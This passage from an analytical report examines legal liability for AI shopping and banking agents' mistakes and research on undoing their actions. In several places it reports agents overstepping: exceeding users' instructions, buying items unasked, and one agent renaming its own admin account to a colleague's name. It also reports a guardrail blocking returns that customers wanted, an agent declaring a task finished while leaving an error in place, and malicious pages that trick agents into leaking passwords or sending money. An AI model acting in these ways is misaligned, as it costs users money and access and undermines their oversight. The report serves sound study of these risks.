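The appeals court distinguished Facebook v. Power Ventures because the judges in 2016 had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook and had discussed only authorisation. That is a fair reading, but Amazon still has a reasonable complaint. Perplexity and Power Ventures did much the same thing from a website operator's point of view, and the result now depends on whether there was access, which nobody argued about in 2016.

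Amazon also argued that Perplexity's servers play an active role because they direct the agent inside customers' password-protected accounts. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters, according to Stockopedia.

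Amazon's account seems to describe who makes the choices better than Perplexity's does. Safari fills in an address the user has saved, whereas an agent may pick the product, the seller and the delivery date. But the statute concerns who enters a computer, not who decides what to buy there. The court left room for Amazon to show, with different evidence, that Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters the computer.

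The court found Amazon's evidence of harm less convincing. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), it found the evidence of security risks limited and thought that customers who had a worse shopping experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen. *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, in The Indian Express, reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon's real concern is advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon may have more than one motive, since it also runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which completes purchases on other retailers' sites.

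### Agents on the provider's computers

When a remote agent such as Operator or Muse opens a web page, the request comes from the provider's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that this design might change the result under the CFAA.

If so, two people could give the same instruction to two agents and get the same purchase, but the agents' makers could be in very different legal positions. The surviving claims about iPhones and iPads may test this, if the Assistant works differently on those devices.

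Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes asking instead whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would have the same right to enter the site as the user, wherever the software runs. The provider would lose that right if it used the user's session for its own purposes, such as collecting prices for a separate business. Wu adapts this from agency law, under which a person acting for another has authority only for the assigned task and whatever that task requires.

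This seems a better test than the location of a server, but it is harder to apply. The website's operator can see the agent's requests but not the user's instructions, so a court may have to establish what she asked for. It is also hard to say how the test applies to an honest mistake. If an agent buys the wrong keyboard while trying to follow the user's instructions, it is still acting for her, and calling the error hacking would be absurd. The CFAA then doesn't help her get her money back.

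### Contracts and technical blocks

The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who direct agents to act in ways that violate them, although Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. A customer could lose her account because of an agent that did exactly what she wanted. This happened temporarily to the investor whose agent overwhelmed the booking service Resy.

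Contract claims can also succeed after an anti-hacking claim has failed. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit decided in 2022 that collecting publicly available data was not unauthorised access. According to Ropes & Gray, the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn and a permanent injunction. But LinkedIn had an agreement with hiQ itself. To win this way against an agent's maker, a website has to show either that the maker accepted its terms, not only the customer, or that the maker unlawfully interfered with them.

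Amazon used its terms against Meta's Muse that September. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a page stating that an unauthorised agent's access broke the conditions they had accepted. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* lists Amazon's three reasons: Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would use the store, Muse didn't identify itself, and it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon was enforcing its agreement with shoppers because of complaints about Meta.

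Websites can also publish a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. Amazon's file named about a hundred programs and marked the whole site off limits to nearly all of them. Muse wasn't listed because Meta had not published a name for it. Listing it would not have blocked it, since programs can ignore the file.

It is unclear whether getting around a technical block would change the result in court. Wu argues that a block aimed at a customer's choice of software differs from a password that keeps her out, because she still has the right to enter the account. The National Law Review lists evading technical restrictions among the facts that could distinguish a future case. Amazon can also pursue claims such as trespass, which the Ninth Circuit didn't decide.

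### The banks' restrictions

Banks have a similar problem, with more money at stake. Press reports in October 2026 described agents that went beyond their users' instructions and banks that struggled to tell authorised agents from other automated visitors. The banks reportedly responded by blocking agents or restricting them to read-only access. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources and don't establish that anyone lost money.

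The caution makes sense even without a confirmed loss. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised if it wants to hold the customer liable. That is difficult when an agent uses the customer's own session, because the bank has no record of what she told the agent to do.

Read-only access is a sensible compromise for many tasks. With it, an agent can add up a month's spending or find a forgotten subscription without being able to pay anyone. It could still misread a balance or reveal a statement to someone else, but those mistakes don't directly move money.

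The bank can easily enforce the restriction if the agent has its own credential. If the agent uses the customer's browser, the bank has to detect it first to avoid restricting the customer too. Blocking every agent that identifies itself also gives companies a reason not to identify their agents, as had happened with Amazon and Perplexity.

### When an agent sends the wrong payment

Suppose a user asks her agent to send $80 to Dana the designer, but it sends $800 to Dana the contractor, who refuses to return it. Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, governs whether the bank has to refund the user. It covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases.

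Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. The definition does not cover transfers by a person to whom the customer gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

The official commentary on the rule covers a very similar situation, in which a customer gives a relative or co-worker access to her account and that person exceeds the authority she gave. The customer is fully liable until she notifies the bank, and any mistake or dishonesty by that person is for the two of them to resolve.

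There are two ways to apply this to the agent:

- If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different law, then the user probably initiated the transfer herself. It isn't unauthorised, because no other person made it.
- If the company behind the agent initiated the transfer, the agent resembles the co-worker. The company exceeded its authority, but the user had given it access.

Both lead to the same result, so she probably bears the $800 loss. She might argue that she handed over a signed-in browser and not a password, but "other means of access" is broad enough that a court could easily include the session.

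The regulation also requires banks to investigate errors, including incorrect transfers. That probably won't help either, because the bank sent the amount it was instructed to send. The user would have a strong claim if the bank's own software had changed her $80 request to $800.

The result can be different when a criminal is involved. If a malicious page tricks the agent into revealing the customer's password, and a thief then signs in and empties the account, the transfer should count as unauthorised. A customer who reports a lost or stolen means of access within two business days of learning about it usually loses no more than $50. If the malicious page instead gets the agent to send the money itself, it is much less clear whether the transfer is unauthorised, because the criminal chose the payment but software the customer had given access to made it.

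The exception for notice also matters after a mistake. Disconnecting an agent in its own app may not count as telling the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised, so a user who stops trusting an agent should disconnect it and also notify the bank.

Regulation Z, a separate rule for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, or if the cardholder benefited. When Operator bought eggs on Fowler's saved card, the shop saw an order from a signed-in customer. That looks like apparent authority, and if Fowler kept the eggs, he also benefited. To get his money back, he would probably have had to rely on the goodwill of the shop, the card company or OpenAI.

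### When an agent orders the wrong thing

A user might instead try to cancel the purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, includes a rule for errors in automated transactions. Section 10 covers a mistake that an individual makes while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", such as a shop's checkout software. She can avoid the effect of the mistake if:

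- the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it
- she promptly tells the shop that she didn't mean to place the order
- she takes reasonable steps to return what she received
- she hasn't used it or benefited from it

The rule fits someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a site that submits the order immediately, but it fits an agent's error badly, because section 10 refers to an error "made by the individual" and this one is made by the user's software. The user could answer that an agent is only a tool, so its errors are hers, just as its access to Amazon was hers. That argument seems reasonable, although the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a different statute.

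She would still have to deal with the first condition. Most online shops show an order summary and ask the customer to confirm it. An agent that clicks through uses up the customer's chance to correct the mistake, even though no human saw the summary. The safeguard then works against the user, because the shop can point out that it asked for confirmation.

If section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. Courts are reluctant to cancel a contract because one side made an error, but they are more willing if the other side knew or should have known about it. A seller might be expected to notice the mistake in an order for 4,000 eggs to a private flat, but not in an order for a dozen.

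UETA also allows software on both sides to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act also requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. A user who told her agent only to compare prices could argue that she never authorised an order. The shop would reply that it had no way to know her instructions, and that she had let the agent into her account. It isn't clear who would win, and few people would go to court over $31.43.

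### The European Union

EU law gives the same user more help, usually whether or not an agent was involved. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If her agent orders the wrong keyboard, she can return it for a refund, though she may have to pay the postage. This right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, such as the eggs.

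The EU's 2015 payments directive also requires a customer to prove her identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, before many online payments. Her approval must be tied to a particular amount and recipient, so if she approves $80 to the designer, the agent can't use that approval to send $800 to the contractor. This resembles the confirmation that would catch the wrong Dana, except that the bank's systems enforce it.

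| Mistake | Who probably bears the loss in the US | Who probably bears it in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends ten times the intended amount | The user | The bank, if she approved a different amount; the user, if she approved the wrong one |
| The agent orders the wrong keyboard | The user, unless the shop accepts returns | The user can usually return it within 14 days |
| The agent orders eggs without asking | The user | The user |
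| A thief uses a password that the agent revealed | Mostly the bank, if the user reports it promptly | Mostly the bank, unless she was grossly negligent |

The EU's protection has limits. The directive lets banks skip the extra check for some payments, such as small ones, and even when they do check, a distracted user can approve the wrong amount. A user who gives an agent her banking password may also be found grossly negligent, and could then bear the whole loss.

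### What the agent's maker owes

The remaining option is to recover the money from the company that made the agent, but its terms usually make this difficult. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, offer the service "as is", put the risk of using its output on the user, and limit the company's total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

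The limit is $240 for someone paying $20 a month and $2,400 for someone paying $200. If an agent sent $5,000 to the wrong person, the $20 subscriber could recover less than 5% of it. Either subscriber would first have to establish that OpenAI was liable. Some places restrict how far a company can limit its liability to consumers.

There is a good argument for making providers pay for at least some mistakes. The user can state her request clearly and read the questions she gets, but only the provider can make the agent ask them. If the agent asks an accurate question and she approves the wrong Dana, it is reasonable for her to bear the consequences. The provider has a much weaker case for making her pay if the agent skips a confirmation that the provider's own policy requires.

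A refund promise limited to skipped confirmations might not cost much for ordinary shopping. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for confirmation in 98% of the financial transactions in OpenAI's tests. Suppose it skips the question before 2% of real purchases, that 5% of those are purchases the user would have refused, and that each costs her $30. The provider would then pay

0.02 × 0.05 × $30 = $0.03 per purchase.

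For $5,000 bank transfers, the same calculation gives $5 per transfer, which might be reason enough for a provider to exclude them or set a limit. The provider would also need a reliable record of whether the agent asked.

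## Undoing an agent's changes: what can be restored

A refund returns a user's money but doesn't undo the agent's changes to her account. Undoing them can take one click or be impossible. Even Operator's five hard-to-reverse errors differed in how fully they could be undone, since a user can restore email labels, given time, but can't unsend an email. If an agent adds the wrong Dana to a project, the user can remove her in seconds, but Dana may already have read the salary sheet.

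Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions by what someone could restore afterwards, and test several kinds of undo on files, databases and browser tabs. Two Much Labs in Singapore published their preprint, *Can You Undo It?*, in November.

### Five classes and three conditions

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
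| R1 | Restorable | Writing the earlier state back exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leads to a state the user accepts | Ask, or stay within a budget she approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

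R3 also includes changes to access and credentials. An action with several effects belongs to the highest class that applies to any of them, and an action the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- A version history, or a copy saved beforehand, contains the full earlier state.
- The user can write that state back with her existing permissions, without anyone else's help.
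- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others. If an agent demotes the user from administrator to viewer, the service's log may record her old role, but she no longer has permission to restore it.

The classes don't measure harm. Operator's misdated medication reminder, for example, was easy to correct but potentially dangerous.

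### Rating 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, the protocol that connects models to outside software. Of these, 333 only read information. They rated 115 (57%) of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible and only 31 (15%) as restorable. These figures describe a chosen set of tools and don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

Developers can already label MCP tools as read-only, destructive or able to reach the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated those labels into their own classes and compared them with the new ratings for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. For 20 tools, the built-in labels would have let the agent act without asking, while the new ratings required it to ask. For another 41, the reverse was true. The built-in labels also can't express compensation.

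In a replay of 1,209 harmless recorded runs, sorting actions this way did not reduce the requests that cause approval fatigue, even though it would let an agent make restorable changes without asking. The new system would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Saving a copy before suitable file changes would have removed just one of those requests. Most of the runs involved customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, where few changes are private edits that software can undo.

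In 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify the harmful action, the new system would have paused before that action every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule. It would have paused in the 11 extra cases only because it treated visiting a web page as a way to leak data. The recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the system's questions, so the replay doesn't measure how much harm users would have prevented.

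The ratings are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. He supplied nine ratings himself, one of them after an AI recommendation, and approved AI proposals in batches for almost all the rest. He rated 148 tools, giving 75 the same class as the draft, 67 a higher class and 6 a lower one.

The disagreement was greatest over the restorable class, which matters most because an agent may use its tools without asking. The sample included all 31 tools in that class, and Sufi kept only one there. He moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible. A company that adopted the draft ratings could therefore let its agent act without asking on changes that can't be fully undone. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change.

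### Keeping a colleague's later work

Restoring an old copy of a file can do new damage if someone has worked on the file since. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a colleague's later edit in some cases, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's change. The results were the same for all four versions of the file.

| Colleague's later edit | Put the saved copy back | Put it back only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
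|---|---|---|---|
| None | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left as it is | File left as it is |

The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to identify which changes came from the agent. If the agent and someone else have both changed the same line, the software leaves the decision to a person.

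The same problem appeared in a database. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the colleague's row. The undo would have passed a test that only compared the database with its state before the agent acted, because the two were identical.

In Git, which records successive versions of a project, the command used to undo the agent's change removes the latest saved version, whoever made it. After a colleague saved a version on top of the agent's, the command removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file stayed on disk.

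A narrower undo worked better in another database test. The software restored only the value the agent had altered, and only if nobody had changed it since. It kept a colleague's changes to other rows and did nothing if she had changed the same row. A project site could apply the same rule to deadlines. If an agent moved a deadline from 3 May to 10 May, the site would restore 3 May only if the deadline was still 10 May.

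These were small local tests of cases the researchers chose, with edits made one at a time. They don't show what happens if a colleague saves her work during the undo.

Browser agents can also lose work that no service has saved. If an agent closes a tab containing a half-written message, reopening the tab may not recover it. In the tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved plain text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. An agent should check for unsaved text before closing a tab it didn't open.

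### Counter-steps in reverse order

When exact restoration isn't possible, the alternative is compensation, a new action that offsets the first. Database researchers developed a form of compensation for long tasks called the saga. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a paper on cloud software, describes how a saga divides a task into steps and pairs each with a counter-step. If a step fails, the software runs the counter-steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

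Suppose an agent sets up a project:

| Order | Step | Counter-step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the Launch project | Delete the project |
| 2 | Invite Dana | Remove Dana |
| 3 | Assign the checklist to Dana | Return the checklist to its previous owner |

To undo all three, the software returns the checklist, removes Dana and then deletes the project. If it removed Dana first, the checklist might belong to someone who could no longer open it. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, guards against this by rejecting a counter-step that would leave an active record depending on a cancelled one. It also keeps the original records, so a user can later see both the mistake and the correction.

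Sagas usually begin their counter-steps when a step fails. The service doesn't detect an invitation to the wrong Dana as a failure, so the counter-steps start only when somebody notices the mistake. *AtomicFaaS* points out that other people can see a step's effects until its counter-step runs. If a saga takes several minutes to undo, or needs the user's approval at each step, strict reverse order would also leave the contractor with access for longer than necessary. The service should suspend her access first and then undo the other steps.

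Researchers disagree about whether anything can compensate for a sent email. *AtomicFaaS* and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) say nothing can. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count a correction as compensation. The answer depends on what the email did. A second message can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a salary.

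Agents make sagas harder to write because they choose their steps while they work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on prompts to a language model for part of the recovery, since the model can make mistakes there too. The *Five-Plane* design instead attaches an explicit counter-action to each action that has outside effects. For an invitation, the counter-action should specify the address from the original request, because an agent told only to "remove Dana" could remove the designer.

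A user may also want to keep some of the work. If she says "I meant the other Dana" after all three steps, the project is still useful. Zhai and colleagues propose undoing only from the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction, here the invitation. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

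### Looking for a way back before acting

An agent could also search for its counter-steps before it acts. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a guardrail that works in this way:

1. People who know the service list which actions reverse or compensate for others, and which have no remedy.
2. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR uses that list and the current state of the account to look for a recovery sequence.
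3. It scores each recovery step between 0 and 1. The sequence receives the score of its weakest step.
4. If it finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.8, it blocks the change.

An exact reversal scores close to 1. A compensating step scores

confidence × (1 − loss),

where both values come from the people who wrote the list. With 95% confidence and a 10% loss, for instance for a cancellation fee, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is high enough. An action with an irreversible outside effect scores 0 and brings the whole sequence down to 0.

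Waghmare and Sufi assign each tool a class in advance, with rules for particular inputs. POLAR also checks the account's current state, which matters when an action is reversible only under some conditions. It can then show the user the proposed recovery steps, or the step that can't be undone. But POLAR only plans the recovery, and Kang and colleagues never ran the recovery steps to see whether they worked.

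POLAR was tested with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest did worse. On shop tasks, five of the six did worse, with one falling from 0.46 to 0.21.

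POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they had irreversible outside effects, but customers may have asked for those changes. This is a plausible explanation for the shop results. Whether an action can be reversed does not determine whether it is the right one.

The airline gains may not come from the search for recovery steps either. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact reversals. The airline list contained none, so this version blocked almost every change, yet its gain (0.087) was about the same as the full system's (0.080). A weak model may do better when it makes fewer changes. The scores measured completed tasks, so they can't show whether POLAR prevented harm.

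POLAR would accept an invitation to either Dana if the list gave "remove member" as the reversal of "invite", and would block both if the list treated the email as an irreversible effect. Looking for a way to undo an invitation can help decide how carefully to check it, but not which Dana is the right one.

### Four changes to an account

Waghmare and Sufi didn't test changing permissions or withdrawing access, but their definitions help with common account actions. The table applies these definitions to four mistakes.

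| Mistake | Is the earlier state available? | Can the user put it back herself? | Has an outsider seen or used the change? | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off project notifications | Yes, if the agent's software recorded it | Yes | No | R1 |
| Changing a password | Usually not from the service | She can usually set a new one, if she still controls the recovery details | Not necessarily | R3 |
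| Making a private project public | Yes | Yes | Possibly | R4 |
| Inviting the contractor as administrator | Yes | Yes, while the user is still an administrator | Yes, the contractor | R3 or R4 |

The notification setting is the simplest to restore. The user can turn it back on, although that doesn't recover the time she lost by missing a message. The software should restore only this setting, because reloading an old copy of the whole page could erase her later choices. Turning off automatic mail forwarding stops further messages from being forwarded but doesn't retrieve those already sent.

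A password fails the first condition by design, because websites normally store it in a scrambled form that they can't turn back into the original, and the agent's activity record should leave it out too. The user therefore needs a new password. If the agent also replaced her recovery phone number, she may have to prove her identity to the company's support staff, which is why this change belongs in R3. A reset may also sign her out on other devices, and she will have to sign in again on each.

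For the public project, the time matters more than the switch. Suppose outsiders visit at random, twice an hour on average. The chance that nobody has seen the project after *t* hours is

e^(−2t),

or about 72% after 10 minutes and 14% after an hour. Making it private again stops new visitors but can't delete their copies. If the project contained a password, the user can still limit the damage by changing that password. She has no such remedy for someone's medical details.

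Dana's invitation combines these problems. Removing the contractor ends her access, but she has still received the email and may have read or copied the salary sheet. The invitation is R3 if treated as a change of access, but R4 if treated as delivering private content to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the line between deliberate and incidental disclosure needs clearer guidance.

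The contractor may also have used her administrator access to invite others, approve an app or create a public link, and removing her might leave all of these in place. If the agent missed the preselected box, she might also still have access to other projects. The user has to check what the contractor did as well as what the agent did. Some of her work may be worth keeping, such as useful comments on the launch plan.

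*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since cancelling an agent's action doesn't remove data that someone has copied. If Dana opened a salary sheet before the agent's invitation to her was cancelled, "Invitation reversed" would be misleading. A better message would be "Dana's access has ended. She opened the salary sheet at 3:10 and may have kept a copy." The service can write this only if it records who opened each file and when.

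### What a service can provide

Whether a user can undo an agent's changes often depends on features the service built for people's own mistakes, such as Gmail's Trash, which keeps deleted emails for 30 days.

| Feature | What it can do after an agent's mistake | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Trash with a retention period | Return deleted items | Anything the user misses until the period ends |
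| Version history | Restore earlier content | Copies outside the service, and often membership or settings |
| Delayed effect | Let the user cancel before a message goes out or an account disappears | Mistakes she notices too late |
| Change notice | Tell her soon after the change | The change itself |
| Audit log | Show what changed, when and sometimes the earlier value | The work of restoring it |

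A delay is the only one of these that can stop an email from reaching the contractor. It works well for someone who notices a mistake right after pressing "Send", but helps much less when an agent works unattended. A ten-second delay would not have helped Robb, who learned only after the buyer had come and gone that Muse had sold his keyboard. A delay for agents should last long enough for the user to see a notice, at least for rare changes such as adding an administrator.

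The notice also has to reach her. An agent clearing out a mailbox might archive the notice about a password change it made. Sending the notice to her phone as well would avoid this. If the agent has changed her email address or phone number, the service should send the notice to the old one.

An audit log gives the user the facts needed for a narrow undo, but other people who need a correction may not be able to see it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that a customer shouldn't need access to an employee's agent software to have a record corrected. Similarly, if an agent wrongly removes a designer from a project, the designer should be able to report the mistake without asking the user to search the agent's history.

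Services could make mistakes easier to reverse by letting software prepare a change before it takes effect. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) proposes interfaces through which software can stage a change, check it and then either commit or revert it. A project site could prepare Dana's invitation, display the resulting member list and wait for the user's approval before sending the email. The user could then correct the person or the role before anyone receives anything. The proposal remains a research agenda, and a site would have to build these functions for each kind of change.

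Agents can achieve part of this on existing sites by doing irreversible steps last. An agent setting up the Launch project could write the checklist and prepare the folders before inviting anyone. If the user changes her mind before the invitations go out, she only has to discard private work.

### Rewinding the agent

Many agent programs have an undo feature that returns the agent to a checkpoint, an earlier point in its work. This restores the agent's conversation and sometimes its local files. It doesn't reverse changes the agent made to the project site's member list, though users can easily assume it does.

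An agent restored from an earlier checkpoint can repeat an action because it has no record of the first attempt. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. Its software restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays him again. Banks can often recognise a repeated request by its unique reference number, but the restored agent generates a new number, so the second payment looks like a separate one. In tests with simulated services, all 10 restored runs repeated the action, compared with none of 10 runs without a restore.

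An error in Dana's invitation could also be harder to notice. Suppose the user rewinds the agent to before the invitation and tells it that she meant the designer. The agent invites the designer and reports that the task is finished, but the contractor is still an administrator and the agent's conversation doesn't mention her. Before continuing from a checkpoint, the agent should therefore compare the project's current member list with a record kept outside the conversation.

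*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information through the company's chat. Signed in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and never changed the name back. It then sent its question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier state would have removed its mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

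Few systems are good at undoing an agent's changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that tries to reverse changes through an application's ordinary buttons and menus, so it doesn't need a special interface from the service. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it can and can't restore. A verifier that doesn't share the agent's conversation then checks the screen instead of relying on the agent's report that it has finished. In the tests, the verifier used the same model as the agent, so the two could still make the same mistakes.

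In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, so users would still need to check the account after a rollback. Two simpler agents using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no restore command and succeeded in none of their 8 trials. TaskVM took about twice as long as letting the model operate the screen directly. In a separate study, 37 people watched replays in which the agent got the same results with TaskVM as with an ordinary chat interface. They trusted TaskVM more and felt better able to recover from mistakes with it.
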